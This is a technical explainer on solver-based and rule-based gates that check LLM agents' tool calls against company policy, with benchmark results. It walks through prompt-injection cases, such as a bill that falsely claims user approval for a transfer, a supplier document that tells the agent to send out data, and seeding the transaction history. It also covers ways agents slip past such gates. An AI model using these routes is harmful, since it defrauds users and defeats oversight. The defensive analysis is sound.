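People can easily overlook this even when explaining the tool. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* uses the example policy "employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave". According to the page, a chatbot that promises leave to someone with three months of service contradicts this policy. As a plain if-then rule, however, the policy does not apply to employees with three months of service. The promise contradicts it only if "employees with 1+ year" is read as "only employees with 1+ year".

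### Consistency and entailment

If-then rules work for one way of testing whether a call is permitted and fail for another. Let P be the policy, F the facts and A the statement that the call is allowed.

The *consistency* test allows a call if P ∧ F ∧ A is satisfiable, which means that permitting the call does not contradict the policy and the facts. Winston and colleagues use this test in their gate.

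The *entailment* test checks whether P and F together force A to be true. A solver can check this by searching for a counterexample, a situation in which P and F hold but the call is not allowed. The gate asserts P ∧ F ∧ ¬A and allows the call only if the result is UNSAT. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics give the general rule that a set of formulas entails a conclusion exactly when adding the negated conclusion makes the set unsatisfiable.

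The two tests respond differently to the same translation error, even when the gate knows all the facts:

| How the rule is written | Consistency test | Entailment test |
|---|---|---|
| *If* the booking is recent and unflown, cancellation is allowed | Allows every cancellation | Correct |
| Cancellation is allowed *only if* the booking is recent and unflown | Correct | Blocks every cancellation |
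| *If and only if* | Correct | Correct |

Under the entailment test, the loose if-then rule gives the correct decision for cancellations at both 31 hours and 7 hours. The gate asserts that the cancellation is *not* allowed. For the late cancellation, at 31 hours, the rule doesn't contradict this assertion, so the result is SAT. The policy therefore doesn't entail permission, and the gate blocks the call. At 7 hours, the rule forces `cancel_allowed` to be true, which contradicts the assertion, so the result is UNSAT and the gate allows the call.

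An entailment test denies calls by default. If the translator omits a permission, the airline will find out when customers complain about wrongly refused requests. Under the consistency test, if the translator omits a restriction, a forbidden cancellation can go through, and nobody may notice. Some of the Bedrock rules that Winston and colleagues had to tighten by hand would probably have worked unchanged under an entailment test.

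But entailment has a trap of its own. Policies often have one clause that permits something and a separate clause with the exception. A literal translation might be:

```
(assert (=> (<= hours 24) cancel_allowed))
(assert (=> (> flown 0) (not cancel_allowed)))
```

Suppose the customer booked 7 hours ago and has already flown one flight. The first rule allows the cancellation and the second forbids it, so the policy and the facts contradict each other. A contradiction entails everything, including permission, so the formulas are still unsatisfiable after adding ¬A. A gate that checks only for UNSAT will therefore let the agent cancel, even though the exception should have stopped it. A gate that tests entailment must also check that the policy and the facts are consistent.

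Running both tests also covers this case and distinguishes four situations. The third column gives the Bedrock tool's names for the same four situations when it checks a chatbot's claims.

| With "allowed" asserted | With "not allowed" asserted | AWS's term | What it means for a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | UNSAT | VALID | The rules permit the call, so the tool can run |
| UNSAT | SAT | INVALID | The rules forbid the call |
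| SAT | SAT | SATISFIABLE | The rules and known facts do not settle the matter |
| UNSAT | UNSAT | IMPOSSIBLE | The rules or the facts contradict each other, and someone should fix them |

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), which builds on earlier work by Gelfond and Lobo, uses similar categories. An action is strongly compliant if the policy and the current state entail that it is permitted, non-compliant if they entail that it is not permitted, and underspecified if they entail neither. *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies an agent's whole plan, also checks entailment at each call. It rejects the plan unless the facts known at that step imply the tool's precondition.

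### When a fact is missing

Even with a perfect "if and only if" rule, the two tests differ when the gate lacks a fact. Suppose the customer booked 7 hours ago but the agent has not looked up the flight status, so `flown` has no value.

Under the consistency test, Z3 searches for any value of `flown` that makes the assertions true. It finds 0 and returns SAT, so the gate allows the cancellation, even though the customer may have flown the outbound flight that morning. Z3 thus gives a missing fact whatever value would make the call permissible. A gate that blocks only on UNSAT, like the one Winston and colleagues describe, has this weakness for any variable that the language model leaves unfilled, unless another assertion restricts its value.

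Under the entailment test, Z3 searches for a value that makes the cancellation *not* allowed. It finds one, such as `flown` = 1, so the gate blocks the call. The counterexample shows which fact could change the verdict, so the gate can tell the agent to look up the flight status and propose the call again.

Amazon's tool handles a similar case in a similar way. In AWS's example, parental leave requires a year of service and a submitted form. A chatbot tells an employee that two years of service are enough, without mentioning the form. The tool returns SATISFIABLE, along with one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. AWS advises comparing the scenarios to find the missing condition, then asking the user about it or adding it to the answer.

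The entailment test requires only the facts that affect the outcome. If the airline let gold members cancel at any time, the gate could allow a gold member's cancellation without knowing when they booked. Similarly, if the booking is 31 hours old and the flight status is missing, both tests block an ordinary customer's cancellation, because no flight status would make it permissible. With a solver, the correct treatment of missing values follows from the test. Ordinary code can handle them too, but the programmer has to decide what each comparison should return when a value is missing.

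Requiring entailment causes more refusals than requiring consistency. Some facts are hard to establish, such as whether a passenger's relative has died, and a gate that requires proof of them will refuse some compliant calls. An organisation could reasonably use consistency for low-stakes changes and entailment for refunds, as long as it chooses deliberately.

### The unsatisfiable core as feedback

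If the agent is told only that its call was refused, it might repeat the call, give up on a legitimate request or invent a reason to give the customer. Winston and colleagues therefore include the core in the prompt for the next attempt. If the core contains a rule on user confirmation, for example, the agent can ask the customer to confirm and then try again.

How helpful this is depends on how the programmer splits the policy into assertions. In the encoding above, one assertion covers both conditions, so the label `cancellation_rule` does not tell the agent whether the problem is the time or the flights. A more useful encoding has a separate assertion for each restriction:

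```
(assert (! (=> cancel_allowed (<= hours 24))
           :named within_24_hours))
(assert (! (=> cancel_allowed (= flown 0))
           :named no_flights_flown))
```

The core for the late cancellation then contains `within_24_hours`. These are "only if" rules, so they work with the consistency test, but entailment would also need an "if" rule.

A core can contain only labelled assertions, as the comments in *SMT-LIBv2 Examples* explain for MathSAT, another solver that reads the same language. If the programmer forgets to label the 24-hour rule, the agent sees the number of hours but not the rule that makes it a problem. A core also doesn't have to be minimal. It may include an irrelevant assertion, such as `flown_fact`, and the agent could then tell the customer that the flights were the obstacle.

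A core also shows only one conflict. If the booking is 31 hours old and the customer has flown a flight, either violation alone is enough for UNSAT, so the solver may report just one. The agent would then learn of the other only after using one of its three retries. This doesn't matter here, since nothing the agent does could make the cancellation permissible. It matters more when the agent can fix the violations, such as a missing confirmation and a missing payment method.

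Feedback about which condition failed also lets the agent look for a call that passes the check without serving the rule's purpose. If a language model fills in the facts, a more insistent description of the situation might lead it to change a value, which could change the verdict.

### Which rules a solver can decide

An SMT solver combines specialised procedures for different kinds of data, called theories. For some theories, these procedures always finish with SAT or UNSAT, at least in principle, but for others no such procedure can exist. Many company rules can be written using only theories of the first kind.

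Comparisons of amounts, dates and counts belong to linear arithmetic, in which formulas may add variables and multiply them by fixed numbers but not by each other. Z3 solves linear formulas over real numbers with the simplex method from optimisation, according to *Arithmetic*, a page of Microsoft's Z3 guide. A time limit such as "cancelled at most 24 hours after booking" is even simpler, because it compares the difference between two times with a constant. Z3 has special solvers for such constraints, based on shortest-path algorithms. Membership tiers, cabin classes and other fixed lists of values are also easy, because they have finitely many cases. For equality between values, including the results of functions about which nothing else is known, LEAP at Chapman's *SMT Solving and Z3* points to congruence closure, a procedure from the 1970s.

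A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. Lecture slides from the Z3 project list conjunctions of linear constraints over real numbers as solvable in polynomial time, whereas the same problem over integers is NP-complete, so the worst cases can take exponentially long. Such cases are unlikely in a gate, because it checks one call at a time and most of the variables have fixed values before the solver starts.

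Multiplying two variables causes more serious trouble. According to Microsoft's guide, no procedure can decide every such formula over the integers, and Z3 may return "unknown" or run forever. For example, a baggage rule might multiply the number of bags by the fee per bag. If the gate has both values, the product is a constant, and if it has only the fee, the formula is linear. The check can become hard only when both values are missing.

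Division can cause a subtler error. Suppose a refund may be at most half the ticket price, and the rule is translated as `(<= (/ refund price) 0.5)`. A passenger with a free ticket asks for a $100 refund. Z3 permits division by zero but leaves the result unspecified, so the solver can assign 100/0 a value below 0.5 and return SAT. The consistency test then allows the refund. The rule `(<= refund (* 0.5 price))` is linear and correctly forbids the refund, because 100 is greater than 0.

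Rules about "every" or "some" member of a group use quantifiers. Z3 can often handle them, but according to Microsoft's guide it is not a decision procedure for quantified formulas in general, because none exists for first-order logic. One common technique inserts concrete terms into a quantified rule, which can create new terms that trigger further insertions without end. Some restricted classes avoid this problem, including formulas that use only constants, universal quantifiers and true-or-false predicates. A gate can usually avoid quantifiers by writing out the condition for each member. For a booking with three passengers, "every passenger has confirmed" becomes three conditions joined by "and".

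Text is harder to avoid. The guide describes Z3's solver for string equations as an incomplete heuristic and adds that the full combination of strings, lengths and regular expressions is undecidable, though Microsoft's page on strings shows many examples that Z3 solves. A rule that an email address must end in the company's domain is normally easy to check when the address is known. String constraints are useless for a rule about the *meaning* of a text, such as whether a complaint mentions a medical emergency. The usual solution is to turn the text into a category before the solver runs. AWS requires this of its customers. Its policy variables can only be true-or-false values, whole or decimal numbers, or members of a fixed list, and its documentation warns against designs that depend on raw strings. The difficult judgement is then left to the language model that chooses the category, and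 the solver cannot check it.

### What to do with "unknown"

A solver can return "unknown" because its procedure is incomplete for the formulas or because it reached a resource limit, as *SMT Solver Outputs* explains for cvc5, another widely used solver. The program can request the reason with `(get-info :reason-unknown)`. A solver can also produce an error instead of a result. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to use Z3, lists errors as a separate outcome, for instance when the input contains a symbol that Z3 cannot interpret. This would happen in a gate if its language model filled in "Gold Plus" as a membership tier and the policy file defined only bronze, silver and gold.

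If calls need positive permission to run, the gate should block all of these cases. With the consistency test, the condition should be "allow on SAT". A programmer who starts from "block on UNSAT" can easily write code that allows everything else, including timeouts and errors. With the entailment test, the natural code is safer, because only UNSAT lets the call through and "unknown" leads to a refusal. The separate check for contradictions must also return SAT before the call is allowed. The gate should not drop a faulty assertion and run the solver on the rest, since that amounts to deleting a fact.

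If a checker blocks calls when the solver times out, the same call may pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. Z3 can also limit the amount of work instead of the elapsed time, which its *RELEASE NOTES* present as a way to avoid this variation. With a work limit, engineers can reproduce a refusal when a customer complains.

A refusal after "unknown" comes without a core, because the solver has not found a conflict. The gate should report to the agent that the check did not finish, so that the agent doesn't tell the customer that the policy forbids the request. Retrying the identical call would probably not help, and handing the case to an employee seems more sensible. If the problem recurs, the remedy is to simplify the formulas. When AWS's own tool returns TOO_COMPLEX, which means that an input exceeds its processing limits, AWS recommends shorter inputs, smaller policies and no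 complicated arithmetic such as exponents.

### Results on the airline tasks

Winston and colleagues tested their gate on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which the agent has 13 tools. GPT-4.1 ran the agent and GPT-4o filled in the values. They ran each task four times and compared the agent with and without the gate.

With the gate, the share of the agent's write calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct write calls, but Winston and colleagues report that overall task accuracy held steady. Both can be true because the right outcome in some airline tasks is to change nothing, so blocking a forbidden change can make one task succeed, while blocking a valid call can make another fail.

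The drop from a half to 29% understates how many invalid calls disappeared, because the number of correct calls also fell. The ratio of invalid to correct calls went from 1 to about 0.4 (29 to 71). If the number of correct calls had stayed the same, the number of invalid calls would have fallen by about 60%. With fewer correct calls, it must have fallen further. Some of this reduction may reflect an agent that attempted fewer changes after being refused.

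Reliability also improved. As k rose from 1 to 4, pass^k (the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed) fell by 40% without the gate and by 26% with it. The benchmark is small, however, so a few tasks could account for this difference. With four runs per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent completed all four times, and each task counts for two percentage points. If both agents had the same pass^1, the difference between 26% and 40% would correspond to at most seven tasks, or to three or four if pass^1 was around 50%.

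A flatter pass^k curve isn't necessarily better, because the decline in pass^k reflects how much a task's outcome varies between attempts. If a faulty rule always blocks the correct call in some task, the agent fails that task every time, which lowers pass^1 but makes the results more consistent. The steady overall accuracy suggests that such failures don't fully explain the flatter curve.

The 29% of write calls that were still invalid after a solver had approved them did not necessarily all break the policy. "Invalid" cannot mean that the tool rejected the call, because, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out, some write tools in this family of benchmarks are deliberately permissive. τ²-bench judges the final database, so a call can be wrong without breaking any rule. If the customer asks for the morning flight and the agent books the afternoon one, the policy may permit both,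 and no policy gate could be expected to catch the mistake. The solver's true miss rate could therefore be considerably lower than 29%.

Real misses probably account for some of the remainder, and they could have several causes. The policy file may still contain loose rules or lack some clauses, despite the manual repairs. GPT-4o may have filled in a wrong value. The consistency test also lets a call through when a decisive value is missing. Each cause needs a different fix, and a better solver would not address any of them.

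Earlier tuning of the rules on the same benchmark probably inflated the result. However, the models are old (OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025), and a current model would probably extract the values more accurately. It would probably also make fewer invalid calls, so the gate would have less to prevent, but the gate's false blocks would be just as annoying.

The experiment's largest gap is that it doesn't compare the solver with a learned check. It shows that this agent did better with a gate and a chance to retry than with neither, but not that the solver was responsible. GPT-4o already had to interpret the situation to fill in the values. Winston and colleagues could have given it the policy and had it judge the call directly, with the same three retries and a written reason in place of the core. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from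 formal logic and how much from having any second check.

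## Where the facts come from

A formal check can allow a forbidden call if one of the facts it receives is wrong, even when its derivation is valid. Some facts are easy to get right, such as a booking time stored in a database. Others, such as whether the customer agreed to something, exist only in the conversation.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to pay an electricity bill, and the bank's policy allows a transfer only after the customer has approved it. An attacker has planted text in the bill that orders a payment to the attacker's account and adds the false claim "the user has approved this transfer", an example from Yu and colleagues. The agent follows the planted text and proposes the transfer. The gate's verdict now depends on how it checks whether the customer approved it.

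### A language model reads the conversation

Winston and colleagues have GPT-4o fill in the facts from the conversation. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design. It turns a written security request into a Python function and verifies the function before deployment. At runtime, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's prompt and output and any other available context. The researchers chose a model for this step because the agent's data may be unstructured, and extraction code would be less flexible.

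A model can recognise "sure, go ahead" as an approval, but it can also invent values. VeriGuard's prompt for writing policies includes an example of this, apparently by accident. The prompt gives the extractor's expected output for the text "Send an email to alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the list of recipients contains `dona@example.com`, which appears nowhere in the text. If the policy forbids emails to addresses outside the company and example.com is the company's domain, the function will approve an address that the extractor made up. The proof about the function remains valid, because it only covers what the function does with the arguments it receives.

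Small error rates add up when a rule needs several facts. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule needs four extracted values and each is independently right 97% of the time. All four are right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, so more than one call in nine is checked against at least one wrong value. Many of these errors are harmless. For example, reading 8 hours instead of 7 doesn't change the verdict on a 24-hour limit. But retries add to the risk. If a single fact blocks a forbidden call and the agent proposes the call four times, the gate extracts that fact four times. With the same 3% error rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong reading is about 11.5%. Real errors are probably correlated, because the same model reads much the same conversation each time.

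In the bank example, the extractor classifies whether the customer approved the transfer, using text that includes the planted sentence and may include the agent's restatement of it. A good model may identify the sentence as coming from the bill and return "false", so the gate blocks the transfer. If it returns "true", the solver or the verified function allows the transfer, and no later step can catch the mistake.

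Extraction can withstand some attacks. VeriGuard stopped every attack in its main tests on *Agent Security Bench*, including instructions hidden in tool outputs. But those attacks didn't target the extractor, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their combination of a model and fixed code may miss sophisticated attacks. The published results for both systems score verdicts, tool calls or whole tasks, so they don't measure how often the extracted values were wrong.

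### Tool results and the user's own turns

NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues, uses ordinary code rather than a language model to collect facts from the fields of real tool results and from the user's messages. It never records claims made by the agent.

In the bank example, the planted sentence is part of the bill's text, and the agent can repeat it only in its own messages. Neither source can establish an approval, however convincing the wording, and the customer's messages contain no approval. A rule that requires approval therefore blocks the transfer.

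Yu and colleagues tested a similar case on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They injected text claiming that the account holder had requested and approved the change and that the payee was already known. The agent proposed a call with the attacker's account or password in 61 of 144 runs, and the gate refused it every time. The rules checked whether the user had requested the change and whether the payee was known. They did not require a separate confirmation, because AgentDojo's users give a single instruction and cannot answer questions.

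Code that reads a user's messages must still interpret them, and here it does so crudely. A payment counts as requested if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the transaction history. Any other change counts as requested if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay", or point the agent to a document to act on. In 7 of the 144 runs, the agent made an injected payment to someone already in the history, and the gate allowed it although the user had not asked for it. In the travel tasks, the gate blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not among its verbs. In an office task, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, but the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the number 1 appeared in the request as a list number.

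Errors of this kind are at least repeatable, so an engineer who finds one can reproduce and fix it. A greater risk is that an attacker gets false data into a field that the gate relies on. Suppose the attacker sends the customer a small payment. The attacker's account then appears in the transaction history, so a rule that allows payments to known counterparties will allow payments to the attacker. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create new records, so Yu and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that such rules also check the direction and age of past transactions or require explicit confirmation.

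Excluding untrusted sources also blocks some legitimate calls. If the electricity company's account number appears only in the bill, the NOMOS banking rules block even the genuine payment. In *ToolFence* (2026), ordinary code labels each argument by whether its value came from the user, a named tool or the model, and a language model then judges the call using these labels. The judge can therefore take into account that the user explicitly asked the agent to get a value from a tool. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) also labels each argument by its source of support, which can be the user's request, the record of authorised actions or a safe default. If an argument has none of these, it is unsupported and the call cannot pass the full authorisation check.

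### A database snapshot and single-use confirmations

The NOMOS gate uses only what the agent's lookups have returned, which may be out of date. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes its policies in Lean, a proof assistant, and has the gate get its own facts. When the agent proposes a call, a trusted program called an adapter takes a snapshot of the database and derives the facts from it. If a flight departed after the agent looked up the booking, the snapshot will include the departure. Each snapshot has a revision, a digest of the data on which the authorisation depends.

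Approvals need a separate record because the database doesn't contain them. For an action that needs confirmation, LeanGuard works as follows:

1. The program that runs the agent builds a proposal containing the exact action, its arguments, the affected resource, the current revision and the details to show the customer.
2. The customer confirms this proposal on a trusted screen, and the program stores a confirmation tied to all of these items.
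3. When the agent proposes the call again, the gate looks for a matching confirmation that nobody has revoked or used.
4. If the gate allows the call, the program records this before the tool runs, so the same confirmation cannot authorise a second call.

In the bank example, the planted sentence is text in a tool output, which LeanGuard never accepts as evidence. No confirmation exists for the transfer, so the gate blocks it and can prompt the agent to ask the customer for one. The trusted screen would then show the attacker's account and the amount, and the customer could decline. An earlier confirmation of a payment to the electricity company would not authorize this transfer, because the recipient doesn't match.

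Single-use confirmations can be inconvenient. NOMOS also uses up a confirmation with each attempt. In one airline conversation, a confirmed booking failed because of a data-format error, the gate blocked the retry, and the agent handed the customer over to an employee. Yu and colleagues defend this behaviour because a retry may differ from what the customer approved. LeanGuard would detect a difference by comparing the arguments, but an identical call can also do harm. If a payment times out, for example, the money may already have been sent. LeanGuard therefore keeps a confirmation marked as used when the outcome is unknown.

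The adapter itself can introduce errors. Sankar and colleagues state their guarantee on the condition that the observed facts match the real environment and that every consequential call passes through the gate. Adapter faults involving price precision caused 72 of LeanGuard's 1,702 refusals on τ²-bench. Those faults only blocked calls, but an adapter that read the wrong database column could also let a violating call through, and the Lean proofs would not detect the error.

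### Missing facts without a solver

With an SMT solver, the effect of a missing fact depends on which test the gate runs. In a gate like NOMOS, it depends on the type of rule. The gate blocks the call if it lacks the fact needed to establish a precondition, but does not block it if the missing fact is the one that would trigger a prohibition.

The rule against cancelling flown bookings can be written either way:

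| What the gate knows | Precondition: block until all flights are shown to be unflown | Prohibition: block while any flight is shown to be flown |
|---|---|---|
| No flight flown | Allow | Allow |
| One flight flown | Block | Block |
| Flight status missing | Block | **Allow** |

The two versions differ only when the agent has not looked up the status. Yu and colleagues' compiler therefore favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation, but nine of its ten airline rules are prohibitions, including the one on flown flights. Agents do sometimes skip the lookup. In the retail tests, 5 of the 40 violations that the gate let through were cases where the agent changed an order without first looking it up, which a rule forbade.

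LeanGuard avoids this problem with fail-closed evaluation, which means that the gate blocks a call whenever it cannot evaluate a relevant condition. A condition can be true or false, or it can produce an error because data is missing or malformed. An error stays an error when negated, which matters because many rules contain "not". If the gate instead recorded a missing flight status as "flown = false", then "not flown" would be true, and the gate would treat missing information as evidence in favour of the cancellation. LeanGuard allows a call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no relevant condition produced an error. Because of this last criterion, the missing status in the table leads to "block" for both types of rule.

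A fail-closed gate can refuse calls that pass the entailment test. For example, if the policy lets gold members cancel at any time, the gate might still refuse a gold member whose booking time is missing, because it could not evaluate the time limit.

Sankar and colleagues also apply the principle to calls whose effects the gate cannot determine. On DTap, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls for this reason. Almost half were general shell commands, and 835 were stock market orders with no stated price. These stops explain few of the failures on harmless tasks. Of the 1,918 harmless cases that the agents solved without the gate but failed with it, only 103 were cases where a fail-closed check was the first thing to stop the agent. Almost all the others failed because the test deployment withheld permission for changes or denied the registration of a patient.

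### Consent in free dialogue

All three designs have trouble when a customer gives consent in ordinary conversation. Suppose the agent offers a flight change for $80, the customer replies, "Fine, as long as it stays under $100," and the price then rises to $120. Deciding whether the customer has agreed to the new price requires interpreting what they said. A proof could cover this only if someone had formally defined which sentences count as consent to which actions, and no such definition exists for free dialogue.

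Sankar and colleagues write that "[t]urning free-form dialogue into a consent record lies outside the verified boundary." Their theorem covers whether a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not whether the customer agreed. The trusted screen would largely avoid this problem, because a click on a specific proposal needs little interpretation. But τ²-bench's simulated customers can't click on such a screen, so the researchers simulated it with a separate call to a language model, which read the proposal, the dialogue and the results of completed tool calls, and decided whether the customer had confirmed. For this one fact, the experiment therefore relied on a language model's reading of the conversation, as the systems of Winston and Miculicich do.

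Some of the generated confirmations were wrong. One left out the customer's payment limit, but the total number of errors is unclear. A language model used as a judge flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed, and 71 of these flags were about whether the customer had consented to an action that had a confirmation on record. The judge had access only to the dialogue and made mistakes of its own, so these 71 disagreements between two models can't be taken as a count of false approvals.

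A real screen would remove this step if the agent cannot influence it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. A request in the chat to "reply yes to continue" doesn't meet this standard, because the agent writes the request and anyone with access to the chat can answer. Moving the request to a separate device is not enough if the agent still writes the text, because the customer then approves the agent's description, not the action. In the bank example, a compromised agent could describe the attacker's transfer as "electricity bill, December". To prevent this, LeanGuard's design has the surrounding program build the proposal from the call's actual arguments, but the customer still has to read the account number before clicking.

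## Rules about sequences of calls and whole plans

The gate needs a record of earlier calls to enforce a rule that each confirmation works only once. This record, which researchers call a trace, lists every call in order, with its arguments and result.

Suppose the invented airline adds three rules for its agent:

- Check the flown status before cancelling a booking.
- Refund each booking at most once.
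- Take the refund amount from the booking record.

The call `refund(booking="B7", amount=240)` doesn't show whether it is the first refund, or whether the agent found 240 in the booking record or in the customer's message. If the database stores refunds, a checker can test the second rule by looking up the booking. But an airline's database is unlikely to record what an agent looked up or where it got a number, so checking the other two rules requires the trace.

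### Temporal order and value flow

A temporal-order rule requires one call to come before or after another. With the tool names adapted to the example, *Soteria* expresses the flown-status rule as

∀c : cancel. ∃c′ : check_unflown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true.

Every call c that cancels a booking must come after a call c′ that checked the same booking and found no flown flights (≺ means "comes before"). Without the condition on the booking, the agent could check one booking and cancel another. Without the condition on the result, it could run the check and ignore the answer. But the formula doesn't limit how old the check can be, so the customer's flight could leave between the check and the cancellation.

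A value-flow rule requires an argument to derive from a particular earlier result:

∀c : refund. ∃c′ : get_booking. c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result ⇝ c.amount.

The arrow ⇝ means "flows into". A temporal-order rule would let the agent look up a $240 booking and then refund $400, as long as the lookup came first. The value-flow rule excludes amounts that the agent invented or the customer supplied. It still allows bad arithmetic, such as a refund of twice the ticket price, because that amount also derives from the booking record. Where the policy fixes the amount exactly, requiring the refund to equal the recorded price is stricter and easier to check.

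"At most once" needs neither notion. It forbids two separate refund calls for the same booking.

### How often agents get the order wrong

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) measured which procedural rules agents break when nothing stops them. They gave seven models tasks that required 2 to 50 calls and were built from 12 kinds of procedure, such as applying a tool to every item in a list and adding up the results. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, which gave no hint of the right procedure. They used a reference run of each task to generate constraints on which branch to take, which arguments to pass, how often to call each tool and in what order.

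Every model did worst on the order of calls, passing 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence, compared with 86% to 98% of those on the number of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks. Some of these violations may be harmless, since the constraints come from a single reference run and another order could sometimes work equally well. The tools are also artificial, so a customer-service agent might have more or less trouble with order.

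### Agent-C: searching for a compliant continuation

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which uses an SMT solver to check each proposed call against the trace. Its rule language has five main predicates. `Before` and `After` require a second call to accompany a given call, `Seq` requires two calls to occur in order, and `Forall` and `Exists` concern the calls to a single tool. The flown-status rule could look like this:

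```
before(
  cancel(booking=b1), True,
  c:check_unflown(booking=b2),
  b1 == b2 && output(c) == true
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the restricted call and the cases in which the rule applies (here, all of them). The rest describes the earlier call that must exist. "At most one refund" is written as a negated `Seq`, which forbids a refund followed by another for the same booking. Rules can also read the database through functions that the tool developers provide, so a rule can compare the refund amount with the recorded price even if the agent never looked up that price.

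Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic, with the position in the trace as a variable. `Before` becomes "for every position t with a cancellation, there is an earlier position t′ with a suitable check". For each proposed call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace, asserts every event observed so far, and has Z3 test whether

trace so far ∧ proposed call ∧ rules

is satisfiable. The formulas leave later positions open, so the solver searches for any continuation that would end the session in compliance. If the agent proposes a cancellation without a check, the result is UNSAT, because no later call can add an earlier one. If a rule requires a receipt after every refund, a refund without a receipt is still SAT, because the receipt can follow. When the agent tries to end the session, Agent-C adds a special end event and tests again. A missing receipt now produces UNSAT.

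This is a consistency test, which works better for future events than for missing facts. Requiring entailment would block every refund, since nothing yet guarantees that the agent will email a receipt. The test can also find conflicts between rules before the agent breaks one. Suppose the airline must email a receipt after every refund but may not email a customer who has opted out. Once the customer opts out, no continuation after a refund can satisfy both rules, so Agent-C blocks the refund. A monitor that evaluates each rule separately would allow it, because the receipt rule isn't broken yet. However, Z3 shows only that a compliant continuation is logically possible, and the agent may not choose it or the email tool may fail.

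Agent-C then tries to get a compliant call from the model. A language model writes a call token by token, and each token comes from a list of candidates with probabilities. With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to these probabilities and can work inside the generation:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, in a fixed grammar.
2. Agent-C checks each argument's type, for example whether an amount is a number.
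3. When the call is complete, Z3 checks it against the trace and the rules.
4. If the result is anything but SAT, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on repeating the violation.

The model keeps its processed prompt, so a retry takes little computation. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and send the full prompt again. With Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, backtracking used 40% fewer input tokens than resending the prompt and completed 39.3% of tasks instead of 36.7%. If no attempt succeeds within the limit, Agent-C records an error that the model can read at its next step.

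Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the original τ-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In the table, conformance is the share of tasks without a policy violation, and utility is the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Conformance, no gate | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, no gate | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
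| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The researchers also wrote 17 scenarios per domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail scenarios (29.4%). With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain.

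Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C returns keeps the trace compliant with its rules. If the scoring uses the same rules, a correct implementation must reach 100% conformance. The utility figures are more informative because the design doesn't guarantee them. Utility rose for every model with Agent-C, but AgentSpec, whose rules can't access the tools' stored data, had slightly higher utility with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks (38.7%). AgentSpec's utility on the retail tasks was only 37.4%.

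Some of the rules are looser than the policy. The retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The published rule accepts any payment ID containing "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. The researchers also gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the trace. As described, the agent decides when to call this tool, so the solver may be relying on the agent's claim that the customer agreed.

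### FORGE: a graph of influences

A linear trace works for one agent in one conversation. When several agents exchange messages, the order of events is less useful, because an earlier event may have had no influence on the action. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), therefore records events in a graph. An earlier version of the system circulated as PCAS.

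The nodes of the graph are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. FORGE orders two events if the same agent or tool produced one after the other, if an agent received a message before it acted, or if one event is a tool call and the other is its result. It treats events without such a connection as concurrent, regardless of their timestamps.

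The rules are in Datalog, a language developed for querying databases. Suppose an agent has to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and proposes an email to an outside address. These rules block the email:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
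Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

`:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The supplier's document is tainted because it is untrusted. The second rule passes the taint on to everything that depends on the document, directly or indirectly. Two similar rules do the same for secrets. The email depends on both the document and the confidential file, so the last rule denies it.

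FORGE's gate, called a reference monitor, evaluates the rules before the email tool runs. A denial overrides any permission, and if no rule applies, the monitor follows the organisation's default. Datalog evaluation always finishes with a single answer, so the monitor can't return "unknown" the way a solver can.

Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so missing facts have the same uneven effect as in NOMOS. A missing approval leads to a block, but if nobody labels the supplier's document as untrusted, the email passes.

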